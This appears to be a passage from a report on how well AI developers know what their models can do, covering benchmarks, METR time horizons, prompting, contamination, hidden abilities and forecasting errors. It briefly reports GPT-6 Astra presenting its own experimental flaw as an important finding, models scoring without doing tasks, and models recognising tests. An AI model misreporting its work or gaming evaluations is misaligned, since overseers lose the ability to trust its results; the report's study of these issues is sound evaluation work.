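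It also depends on whether anyone can recognise the right answer. On average, one of 1,000 attempts is right, but someone who picks an answer at random still has only a 0.1 per cent chance of choosing it. If a computer can check each answer perfectly, as with a proof in a formal language, the right one is easy to find. But suppose the checker accepts every right answer and also 1 per cent of wrong ones. It will accept about ten wrong answers for every right one, so an accepted answer is right only about 9 per cent of the time. For an accepted answer to be more likely right than wrong, the checker must accept fewer than one in 1,000 wrong answers. Few people could check a legal strategy or career advice that well.

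*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts tasks by a model's chance of success on one attempt, from tasks it has practically no chance of solving to tasks it solves reliably. The paper sets a minimum success rate for reliability so that lucky guesses don't qualify. Unless that minimum is very low, the model in the table counts as unable to solve its problem. But a system that runs the model 3,000 times with the same weights and checks every answer perfectly does solve it reliably.

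A model isn't capable of a task just because it has some chance of doing it. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that ignores its input and picks every token at random. It could produce a correct proof, or any other text. If it chose from 100,000 tokens, its chance of producing one particular 20-token answer would be 1 in 10^100, and no realistic amount of computing would make that useful. A 1 in 1,000 chance can be useful, because 1,000 attempts may cost only a few dollars. Harding and Sharadin note that even one success may be a concern for some harmful abilities, so the standard of reliability should depend on the task.

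An average score can also hide how a model's successes are spread across problems. If a model scores 0.1 per cent on a test of 1,000 problems, it may have a small chance of solving each one, or it may always solve the same one and no others. Repeated attempts would let it solve many more problems in the first case, but no more in the second.

A model's weights, the prompt and the method of choosing each word still determine its chance of solving a given problem, whether or not anyone has measured it. A developer who ran the model in the table 100 times would have about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no successes, and might well conclude that it couldn't solve the problem.

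### A single measure of intelligence

There are facts about what a model can do on particular tasks, but people who ask how intelligent an AI is usually want a more general level that summarizes all those facts.

The best-known attempt to define one is by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who proposed in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They made this exact with the formula

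Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

π is the agent, and μ is an environment, such as a game, that gives out rewards. V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. The sum covers every environment a computer could produce, and each extra bit of program halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count for more.

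This measure gives every agent one number and doesn't depend on any human exam. But nobody can use it directly, because no program can work out K for every environment. K also depends on the programming language. Suppose the only environments were two games, A and B. In one language, A takes 3 bits and B takes 5, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. In another language, the lengths are reversed, so the weights are too.

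| Agent | Reward in A | Reward in B | Intelligence, first language | Intelligence, second language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.106 | 0.050 |
| Second | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.094 | 0.141 |

Changing the language reverses which of the two agents is more intelligent. Jan Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that a suitable choice of language can put the same agent near the top or the bottom of the scale. The definition states precisely what general intelligence might be, but someone still has to decide which environments matter most.

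### Why scores rise together

A system could have a capability level without a formula for combining its abilities if those abilities were correlated closely enough. Human abilities are correlated to some extent. Someone who is good at arithmetic tends to have a larger vocabulary than average, and psychologists call the common factor behind such correlations *g*.

Models' scores on different benchmarks are also correlated. In *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (2023), David Ilić analysed the results of 1,232 language models on one public leaderboard and 88 on another, and found that a single factor accounted for 85 per cent of the differences in performance. Combining many benchmarks into one index would make little sense without some correlation of this kind.

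But a correlation like this depends heavily on which models are in the sample. Across a whole primary school, children with bigger feet read better because they are older. Among children of the same age, the connection mostly disappears. Suppose a model's score in each subject is its general level plus an independent quirk for that subject, with a standard deviation of 3 points. If general levels have a standard deviation of 12 points, as they might in a sample of old and new models, scores in two subjects will have a correlation of 0.94. If that standard deviation is only 3 points, as it might be among leading models released around the same time, the correlation will be 0.5.

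Epoch AI's figures are consistent with this. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee scored GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. By subject, Astra scored 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, below Fable 5.1's 167. The six-point gap between Astra's two subject scores is three times the gap between the models' overall scores. Both models are far ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scores 130, and no reasonable choice of subjects would change that.

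Some people argue that an AI has no single level of capability comparable to an IQ. IQ tests are meant for people, and they work because human minds resemble one another. Machines seem to have acquired abilities in the wrong order. Many people once regarded chess and logic as the height of thought, but computers mastered chess long before they could write a decent letter. In 2023 the best models wrote fluent essays but miscounted the letters in a word. Models also gain abilities from tools and further training, so it isn't clear what would have the IQ.

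Ilić's results show that AI abilities do correlate, so some versions of this argument go too far in denying any correlation. But the argument is right that people want an IQ score to predict how someone will do at things they haven't tried yet. Almost anyone who knew that a 2023 model wrote better than most students would have expected it to be able to count letters, which models at the time often failed to do.

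That weakness has largely gone. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, writes that the unevenness of Claude Fable 5.2 is no longer about simple errors, which makes it harder to describe. He defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done with a computer, and he thinks Fable 5.2 almost meets this definition. A system could meet it and still have large gaps, because it only has to match most experts on most tasks. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, similarly objects that the phrase "human-level AI" doesn't specify which humans or which capabilities. He prefers to rate systems separately on autonomy, generality and intelligence. That is an improvement, but his intelligence rating, which covers competence at cognitive tasks, still combines skills as different as poetry and accounting.

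Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI's effects depend on power, the ability to change one's surroundings, and that intelligence is the wrong quantity to measure. People today have much the same brains as people did several thousand years ago but are far more powerful, because they have better tools and more knowledge. Abilities can also take a long time to have effects. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until their owners reorganised them around it.

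"AI as Normal Technology" is right that a high score need not mean much in practice. It gives the example of GPT-4's bar exam result, which is weak evidence that the model could practise law, because the exam mostly tests knowledge and a lawyer's most valuable work has no single correct answer. But developers still need to know what a model can do, because its power depends on access as well as ability, and access can change quickly. A model that can manage a company's accounts has no power over them until somebody gives it the password, which takes a minute. A developer who knows only how much power a model has today could therefore be badly wrong about how much it will have tomorrow.

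### A tie and a gap of 17 points

Epoch AI's tests of models on its own staff's work show how much an overall score can leave out. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch had given six models 11 realistic tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Epoch graded the results against the standards it sets for employees. A score of 100 per cent would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

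The two leaders in that round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65 per cent. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) still counts this as failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those pieces of work if a person had submitted it, and the models may have met mainly the easier requirements. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying so little room to answer that 22 per cent of runs returned nothing, then reported this as an important finding about those models. But the researchers had already dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try.

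*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a second round, held in November with newer models. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65, although the two had roughly tied on Epoch's index. If the two rounds are comparable, OpenAI's model had gained several points on the index since October without improving on the work tasks.

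The same two models rank in the opposite order on another set of tasks. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology, though they called the model bad at software engineering. They chose fields in which they expect the leading models to be most valuable and left out others, such as real estate.

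| Measure | Better model |
|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Roughly tied |
| Epoch's own work, average grade | Claude Fable 5.2, by 17 points |
| Epoch's own work, tasks done to the employee standard | Neither did any |
| GDPx | GPT-6.2 Astra |

A dozen or so tasks from one research organisation are a small sample, and some of the 17 points may be due to which tasks Epoch chose. The study also measured performance, and GPT-6.2 Astra might have done better with different tools or instructions. Still, the four results don't contradict one another, because they are answers to different questions.

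The second and third rows differ mostly in how strictly they define success. A model that meets 82 per cent of the requirements may rarely meet all of them in one task, just as a model that gets most steps right may rarely finish a ten-step problem. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* also uses a strict standard, counting a freelance project as a pass only if human judges find the AI's work at least as good as a paid professional's. Claude Fable 5 passed on 15.8 per cent of projects, compared with 2.5 per cent for the best system when the test came out. Someone could truthfully say that Fable 5 fails most of these projects, or that it passes nearly twice as many as Anthropic's Opus 4.8, which passed on 8.3 per cent.

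### Questions that have an answer

A model probably has no single true level of intelligence that is independent of the tasks chosen to measure it. If "developers don't know how intelligent their systems are" meant that they had failed to find such a level, it would be true but uninteresting, because nobody could find it.

A system's capability level can sensibly mean its average performance over a stated collection of tasks. This average is useful for comparing models released years apart, but it is a poor way to choose between two released in the same month. A developer can also know the average quite precisely without knowing whether the model can do a particular task.

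Developers most need to know whether a model could do a specified task, to a specified standard, if someone put a specified amount of effort into getting it to. The effort includes the prompts, the tools, the number of attempts, any way of checking answers, and any further training. For example, a company might ask whether a skilled person with $10,000 and a month could use its new model to break into a hospital's network. That question has an answer before anyone tries, just as an untested bridge has a breaking load. The answer may be a probability, but a developer can still be wrong about it. One success would show that the model can be used this way, but testers might fail only because they hadn't found the right prompt.

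## Why test results can fall below or above what a system can do

One genuine success is enough to show that a model has an ability, but failures show only that the methods the testers tried didn't work. Another method might still succeed, just as a key that isn't in the three rooms someone has searched might be elsewhere in the house.

Repeating a test helps, but less than it seems to. If a model fails all 300 independent attempts at a task, testers can be 95 per cent confident that its chance of success on each attempt is below about 1 per cent (as a rule of thumb, 3 divided by the number of attempts). But that limit holds only for the prompt and tools they used. With a better prompt, the same model might succeed nine times out of ten.

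Successes can also mislead, because a model's training data may have included the test questions. A score can therefore understate or overstate what the system can do, and sometimes experts can't agree which.

### One added sentence

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, tested an OpenAI model from the GPT-3 family on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems. It got 17.7 per cent right. When they began its answers with the words "Let's think step by step", the same model, with its weights unchanged, wrote out its reasoning and got 78.7 per cent right.

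The table shows how the same model did with four kinds of prompt, on MultiArith and on a harder set called GSM8K.

| Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 17.7% | 10.4% |
| Eight solved examples, answers only | 33.8% | 15.6% |
| The question and "Let's think step by step" | 78.7% | 40.7% |
| Eight solved examples with the reasoning written out | 93.0% | 48.7% |

A researcher who had tried only the first two prompts would reasonably have concluded that the model was bad at school arithmetic, because giving solved examples was the standard way to help a model at the time.

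Writing out the steps probably helps because a model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token. A model that answers immediately has to solve the whole problem with the computation for one or two tokens. If it writes 100 tokens of reasoning first, it can do far more computation and use its intermediate results.

The added sentence didn't help on every test. On a set of everyday common-sense questions, the model's score fell from 68.8 to 64.6 per cent. On a test made up of yes-or-no questions, the model got only 12.7 per cent right without the added sentence, far worse than random guessing. The score rose to 54.3 per cent when Kojima and colleagues changed the words that asked for the final answer. The model probably scored so low at first because its replies didn't contain a plain yes or no, rather than because it lacked knowledge.

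Developers later made this kind of reasoning part of training. A model writes out an attempt at a problem, and a program gives it a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Training then makes the rewarded attempts more likely. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) credits reinforcement learning with much of the recent improvement in reasoning, and mentions OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 among the leading examples. Such models reason at length without a special prompt, so a tester no longer loses 60 points by leaving that sentence out, but developers could train models this way only after somebody had discovered the trick.

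### What tools and extra attempts are worth

Prompts and calculators help with different tasks, so the gains from them are hard to compare. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) converted such gains into a common unit in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. Suppose a model trained with computation *C* does as well on a test with a calculator as a model trained with *C*′ does without one. The calculator's compute-equivalent gain is then *C*′/*C*. If the gain is 5, giving the model a calculator raises its score on that test as much as training it with five times the computation.

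"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" reviews five kinds of improvement: tools, prompts, programs that organise a model's work, ways of choosing among several answers, and better data for further training. Most of the improvements it covers raised test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would have. Further training typically cost less than 1 per cent of the cost of the original training.

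Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights, was trained to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat the full GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on tests of facts and arithmetic, even though Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-3 had used 20 times as much training computation. Another way to improve results is to generate 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and have a second model pick the best. On one test, this helped as much as increasing training computation more than 26-fold, though each answer took about 200 times as much computation to produce.

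These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and didn't have high confidence in any single estimate. The gains are also narrower than those from more training. Teaching GPT-3 to follow instructions improved its results on tests of following instructions as much as multiplying its training by more than 3,900 would have, but it didn't improve results on many other language tests. So a model that gains a factor of 20 on one benchmark isn't necessarily as capable overall as one with 20 times the training.

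The people who use a model after its release will have calculators and search engines, and some will invent methods the developer never tried. Davidson and colleagues suggested that developers leave a safety buffer, taking precautions when a model's measured abilities are somewhat below the dangerous level. This is sensible, but nobody knows how wide the buffer should be, because that depends on improvements no one has invented yet.

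### Small blue circles

Researchers can disagree about whether a new prompt revealed a language model's ability or supplied part of it. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) left less room for disagreement by studying a simpler case. They trained small image-generating networks on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then asked for small blue circles, which the networks had never seen.

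With ordinary prompts, some of the five training runs produced small blue circles almost every time from about step 8,000, and others never did. The researchers also tried two unusual methods on copies saved during training. One exaggerated the colour in the prompt, asking for a stronger blue than any in the training data. The other strengthened the part of the network's internal activity that corresponded to blue, without changing the prompt. Both methods worked in all five runs from about step 6,000.

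So for about 2,000 steps, the networks could combine "small" with "blue" but didn't do so when given ordinary prompts. In some runs, this gap lasted until the end of the run. The same thing happened with photographs of faces. One network never produced a woman in a hat from an ordinary prompt in 2 million steps of training, but it did when the researchers adjusted its internal activity.

Before step 6,000, both methods failed, and they began to succeed at about the same time. Because the methods are quite different, this gives some idea of what a real lack of ability looks like. If very different methods all failed on a large model, that would be better evidence that it lacked the ability than many failures of one method.

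Park and colleagues noted that their pictures were simple and mostly artificial. They also knew exactly which ability to look for, as did the researchers who drew abilities out of earlier copies of language models by inserting attention patterns.

Systems with the same test score can respond differently to further training. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested two copies of OLMo 2, a predecessor of Olmo 3, from different points in its training. Both solved 3.5 per cent of a set of newly generated arithmetic problems. The researchers then trained both with the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers. In their best runs, one copy reached 8.5 per cent and the other 55 per cent.

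Mao and colleagues define reachability as the highest score one can expect a model to achieve after a specified kind and amount of further training. A developer can't determine it from the model's current score.

### Rewards from a coin toss

In 2025 Shao and colleagues reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba model specialised in mathematics, improved even when it was trained with rewards that had nothing to do with whether its answers were right. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, reports that random rewards raised the model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 21.4 percentage points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1.

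Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the model can't have learned any from them. The training probably got the model to use an ability it already had, as "Let's think step by step" had done for the earlier model. Shao and colleagues proposed that this could happen through clipping, which limits how far one training update can change the probability of a token. They argued that under random rewards this limit favours whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen tended to reason in a style like computer code, which suited these problems.

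Wu and colleagues suggested instead that the model had memorised the problems. They gave it only the first 60 per cent of each of the 500 problems in MATH-500. It completed 54.6 per cent of them word for word, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B, and it gave the right answer to 53.6 per cent without having seen the whole question. In one case, they supplied the opening words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". A related Qwen model filled in the rest of the original question, about powers of 2, and solved it, while Llama-3.1-8B made up a different question.

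The model completed questions exactly from their openings too often for guessing to explain, so many of them must have been in its training data. This is called contamination. When the model was given 100 problems from a test released after it was, it completed none of them exactly.

Wu and colleagues then wrote a program to generate long arithmetic expressions that couldn't have been in anyone's training data. On these, correct rewards led to steady improvement and random rewards didn't. They concluded that random rewards had led Qwen to retrieve answers it had memorised. They also found that part of the gain came from the model adapting to the official chat format, which had made its starting score too low.

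But Mao and colleagues later got gains from random rewards on newly generated problems too. They also replaced each training question with meaningless tokens, keeping only the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. OLMo 2's accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5 per cent to 68.5 per cent in its best run, which memorised questions can't explain because the training prompts contained none. When they removed the instruction as well, accuracy never rose above 23 per cent.

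However, a system's best run can be misleading. In another experiment, researchers trained copies of OLMo 2 in 16 runs with random rewards, using answers that an earlier copy had written. The best run rose from 13.5 to 80 per cent, but the average gain was only 4.5 points, so the other 15 runs must have gained less than half a point on average. When the copies trained on their own answers, the average gain was 13.7 points, which is too large for a single lucky run to explain.

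| Finding | Hidden ability | Contamination |
|---|---|---|
| Random rewards help Qwen on MATH-500 | Fits | Fits |
| Qwen completes problems from their openings | Doesn't explain it | Fits |
| Random rewards don't help Qwen on new arithmetic | Hard to explain | Fits |
| Random rewards sometimes help OLMo 2 on new problems | Fits | Doesn't explain it |

Both explanations are probably partly right. Contamination accounts for a good part of Qwen's gain, and random rewards can occasionally bring out an ability that a model wasn't using. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open because the studies used different prompts, models and settings. A developer who had only the first row could not have told which explanation was right. The hidden-ability explanation implies that Qwen was better at mathematics than its original score indicated, while the contamination explanation implies that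 even that score was too high.

### Scores that are too high

Suppose that a share *c* of a test's questions was in the training data and the model has memorised all of them, and that it would get a share *p* of new questions right. Its score will be

*c* + (1 − *c*)*p*

If 40 per cent of a test's questions leaked into the training data, a model that gets all of those right and half of the others will score 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 70 per cent. A developer who knows what share leaked can work backwards to the 50 per cent the model would score on new questions. But that share is hard to find out, because a question may appear in the data in another language, or in a forum post that discusses the solution without quoting the problem.

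New questions solve this problem, but they don't prevent over-practice. A learner driver who drills the streets around the test centre may pass, even on a route she hasn't driven, without being much good elsewhere. Similarly, developers train models heavily on mathematics and programming because a program can check the answers, and most benchmarks use such tasks for the same reason. A high score on new programming problems is evidence of skill at such problems, but weaker evidence of skill at work whose quality takes an expert weeks to judge.

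An accurate score can also mislead people about how much a model will help them. By 2025, leading models did well on written biology questions, which led to fears that they would help untrained people with laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) tested this in a randomized trial with 153 novices in a laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks.

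This is much better evidence than a written test, because it measures the thing people were worried about. But "no significant difference" doesn't mean no difference. Suppose a trial divides 153 people into two roughly equal groups, and AI raises the success rate from 50 to 60 per cent. The trial would fail to find a significant difference about three times in four. The result also applies only to mid-2025 models and to people who may not have known how to use them well. Some of the gap between the written scores and the laboratory results could therefore be because the novices didn't draw out everything the models could do, in which case the models could have helped a more skilful user more.

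### Measuring ability in hours

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, avoids some of these problems by giving models long practical tasks, mostly in software, and keeping the tasks private. It reports the results as a time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as how long a human expert takes on tasks that the model completes with a given probability, usually 50 per cent. A model with a four-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes an expert four hours, though the model may finish it much faster.

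METR pays skilled people to do the tasks, averages their times, and fits a curve to each model's results. In a simple form, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

P(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *h* is the horizon and *k* sets how quickly success falls off with length. With a four-hour horizon and *k* = 1, the chance of success is 80 per cent on a one-hour task, 50 per cent on a four-hour task and 20 per cent on a 16-hour task.

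The curve describes an average. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours, but on tasks of about that length, it succeeded every time on a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which reported that the best horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth has since sped up, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or roughly a tenfold increase each year. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks whose answers a program can check.

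METR needed the new tasks because models had outgrown the old ones. It warned that measurements above 16 hours on the old set were unreliable. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives an example from March. METR, where she works, had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

This example shows why the range was so wide. Suppose the longest tasks in a test take 16 hours, and *k* = 1. A model with a 20-hour horizon should pass about 56 per cent of them, and one with a 60-hour horizon about 79 per cent. If there are only ten such tasks, a threefold difference in horizon produces only about two extra passes, which can easily be due to luck.

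Longer tasks would help, but people have to do them first to establish how long they take. If three experts each spend 100 hours on a task, METR pays for 300 hours of skilled work to time a single task. The tasks also go out of date quickly. If the best model's time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a test whose longest tasks are four times the current horizon will last about seven months before a newer model catches up. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people it tests, so human results are becoming less useful as a standard.

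Estimates of how long the tasks take people are uncertain too, which makes any particular model's time horizon less certain than the speed of progress. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent under every assumption it tested. Allowing for people who had tried a task and failed raised the horizons themselves by 28 to 47 per cent, and a consistent error in the human times as large as the spread between individual people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

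Task length is also an uneven scale for measuring AI capability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

METR's tasks have clearer instructions and a more definite standard for success than most work, and METR has found that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result. It has begun to add tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful.

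Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that time horizons greatly overstate what models can do in practice. He compared horizons estimated from METR's data with figures from OpenAI and Google for work inside those companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

A gap that size is hard to dismiss, but it doesn't quite measure METR's error. The estimates come from converting scores on Epoch AI's index into horizons, not from METR's own measurements. The 80 per cent standard is also very sensitive to tasks that nobody could do, as Naam discusses. If a fifth of the requests inside a company are impossible or too vague, even a perfect model can't succeed more than 80 per cent of the time on tasks of any length. Real work does contain vague requests, though, so Naam's figures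 may be the better guide to how much a model would help a company next week, while METR's better indicate what it can do with a well-defined problem.

### Whether enough effort closes the gap

Much of the evidence that models can do more than their scores suggest comes from testers who didn't try very hard. Kojima and colleagues raised scores by adding just one sentence to the prompt. Large companies and specialist evaluators now put far more work into getting the best performance from models, so they may no longer miss much.

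Before a full evaluation, METR tries a new model on a set of practice tasks. It chooses among several programs that give the model tools, and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the model six times on each task, about 1,000 runs in all, and checks for runs that hit a length limit. Reviewers also look for runs in which the model got the score without doing the task, so the process corrects scores that are too high as well as scores that are too low. It usually takes at least one to two weeks.

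Developers can help evaluators interpret test results by disclosing what they know about a model. When METR evaluated GPT-5, OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about the model. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) records that the answers made METR more confident that the measured abilities weren't misleading.

All this surely narrows the gap between test results and what a system can do. Testers who routinely try long reasoning, tools and repeated attempts won't repeat the mistakes of 2022, and current models have much of that built in. But this argument is strongest for methods that people already know. A week or two of testing is also short compared with the months that users will spend on the model afterwards, and METR skips some releases for lack of staff.

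More access doesn't always bring certainty. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR looked at confidential evidence on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations remained very unsure how to put it together. How much AI speeds up research is harder to determine than whether a model can do a given task, but it is the kind of question developers most want to answer. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which makes their results weaker evidence of what they would do elsewhere.

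A score can stop rising with further effort and still be below what the system can do. In Kojima's tests, the model got 33.7 per cent of the MultiArith problems right with two solved examples in the prompt, and 33.8 per cent with eight. On GSM8K it scored 15.6 per cent both times. A developer who saw only these scores could have concluded that the model had reached its limit, but a different kind of prompt would have more than doubled its score on both tests.

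Agreement between teams that work separately would be better evidence. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and marking some, releasing them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose two teams each find 40 worrying abilities in a model. If 38 are on both lists, the same method gives an estimated total of 40 × 40 / 38, or about 42, so the teams have missed almost nothing. If only 20 are on both lists, the estimate is 80, and the teams have missed about 20. This assumes that the teams search independently. If both use the same methods, they will find and miss the same abilities, and the estimate will be too low.

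Developers could also check the testers by training a model to show some harmless skill only under unusual conditions, then giving it to a team that doesn't know what the skill is. If the team regularly found such skills, developers would have more reason to trust it when it reported finding nothing. However, a skill hidden on purpose may be easier or harder to find than one that training produced by accident.

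The most direct evidence of how much testers miss would come from what users do after release. Before releasing a model, a developer could publish a list of the hardest tasks of various kinds that it thinks a skilled user could get the model to do with a stated budget. A year later, outsiders could compare that list with what users had managed with the same weights. If users rarely went beyond the list for several models in a row, including models that were much better than their predecessors, there would be good reason to think the testers were finding nearly everything the models could do. The limits would have to be tight enough that users could plausibly exceed them, because a developer that listed almost every task could not be shown to have missed anything.

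## How far wrong developers could be

The five premises support the modest claim that developers don't know exactly what their systems can do. Developers could still be roughly right, just as a supermarket doesn't know exactly how many people will come in tomorrow but knows there won't be a million. Some people draw the more alarming conclusion that a system could be far more capable than its developers believe. Whether they are right depends on how large developers' mistakes are likely to be, and the best guide to that is the mistakes people have already made.

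Scores on different tests are hard to compare, so it helps to measure mistakes in years of progress. If a system reaches a level in 2022 that forecasters expected in 2025, they were wrong by three years.

### Forecasts and results

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, ran a contest in which skilled forecasters competed for $30,000 in prizes by predicting the best scores on several AI benchmarks over the next four years. His *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) compares their forecasts for the first year with the actual results.

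| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images altered to fool the network | 70.4% | 66.6% |

When the forecasting contest began, the best score on MATH was 6.9 per cent. The forecasters predicted 52 per cent for June 2025, which Steinhardt thought was surprisingly fast progress. Google's Minerva nearly reached that score at the end of June 2022, about three years early, with 50.3 per cent. On altered images, the forecasters predicted slightly too much progress.

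Minerva also shows how much a developer can get out of a model it already has. Google started with PaLM, which it had published less than three months before Minerva and which scored 8.8 per cent on MATH. Further training on scientific papers and mathematical web pages raised the score to 33.6 per cent. Having the model answer each problem many times and taking the most common answer raised it to 50.3 per cent. Anyone who had relied on PaLM's original score would have underestimated what the model could be made to score by a factor of almost six.

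Later panels made similar mistakes. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI specialists and superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events, when an AI would reach the gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The typical specialist said 2030 and the typical superforecaster said 2035, but systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in July 2025. The specialists had given this an 8.6 per cent chance by 2025, and the superforecasters 2.3 per cent. The same people expected hydrogen made with renewable power to become cheaper than it did, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general.

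Most of these forecasters were outsiders predicting systems that didn't exist yet. A company that has just tested a finished model has much better evidence, so the forecasters' errors don't imply that Google was three years wrong about Minerva after running it.

But people close to the work are still surprised by how fast AI improves. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's team had not expected much acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz was surprised mainly that they had not expected it.

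### Trying 4,000 problems

Developers often learn what a model can do by giving it a hard task and waiting for the result. An unreleased OpenAI model attempted about 4,000 research problems in mathematics during testing, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026). OpenAI posted the results in October 2026 as 722 manuscripts in 372 groups. Most results took, on average, as much computing as ChatGPT Pro uses in about three hours of thinking, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

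OpenAI must have expected some successes, or it would hardly have made 4,000 attempts. But it had to run the model to find out which problems the model could make progress on. The count of 372, about 9 per cent of the total, is a minimum of what the model could do, because it mostly got a single prompt per problem. A second attempt at the other 3,600 or so might have added hundreds of results, or hardly any.

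The cryptography findings announced on 5 December 2026 are more serious. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, the two companies wrote that while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and saw no immediate threat to the public. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

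Neither case shows how wrong anyone was, because there is no record of what the companies had expected. Both companies also found the weaknesses before releasing the models, which is the purpose of testing. Still, two companies made such discoveries separately, which suggests that the ability wasn't a fluke of one training run. A third company with a similar model should probably assume that its model can do the same, whether or not it has tested for this.

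A small mistake about a model's abilities can also have large consequences. A model slightly too weak to break a cipher is harmless to the people who rely on that cipher, but a slightly stronger one might not be. A developer could be nearly right about such a model's general level and still be wrong about the one ability that mattered most.

### Expecting too much

Researchers have overestimated AI since the field began. Herbert Simon, one of its founders, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do.

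Developers still make this kind of mistake about their own products. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from a list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-5 had instead found solutions that other people had already published. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, explained that "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution. A year later OpenAI's models were solving research problems, but OpenAI still had to withdraw three of the 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them, because of a sign error.

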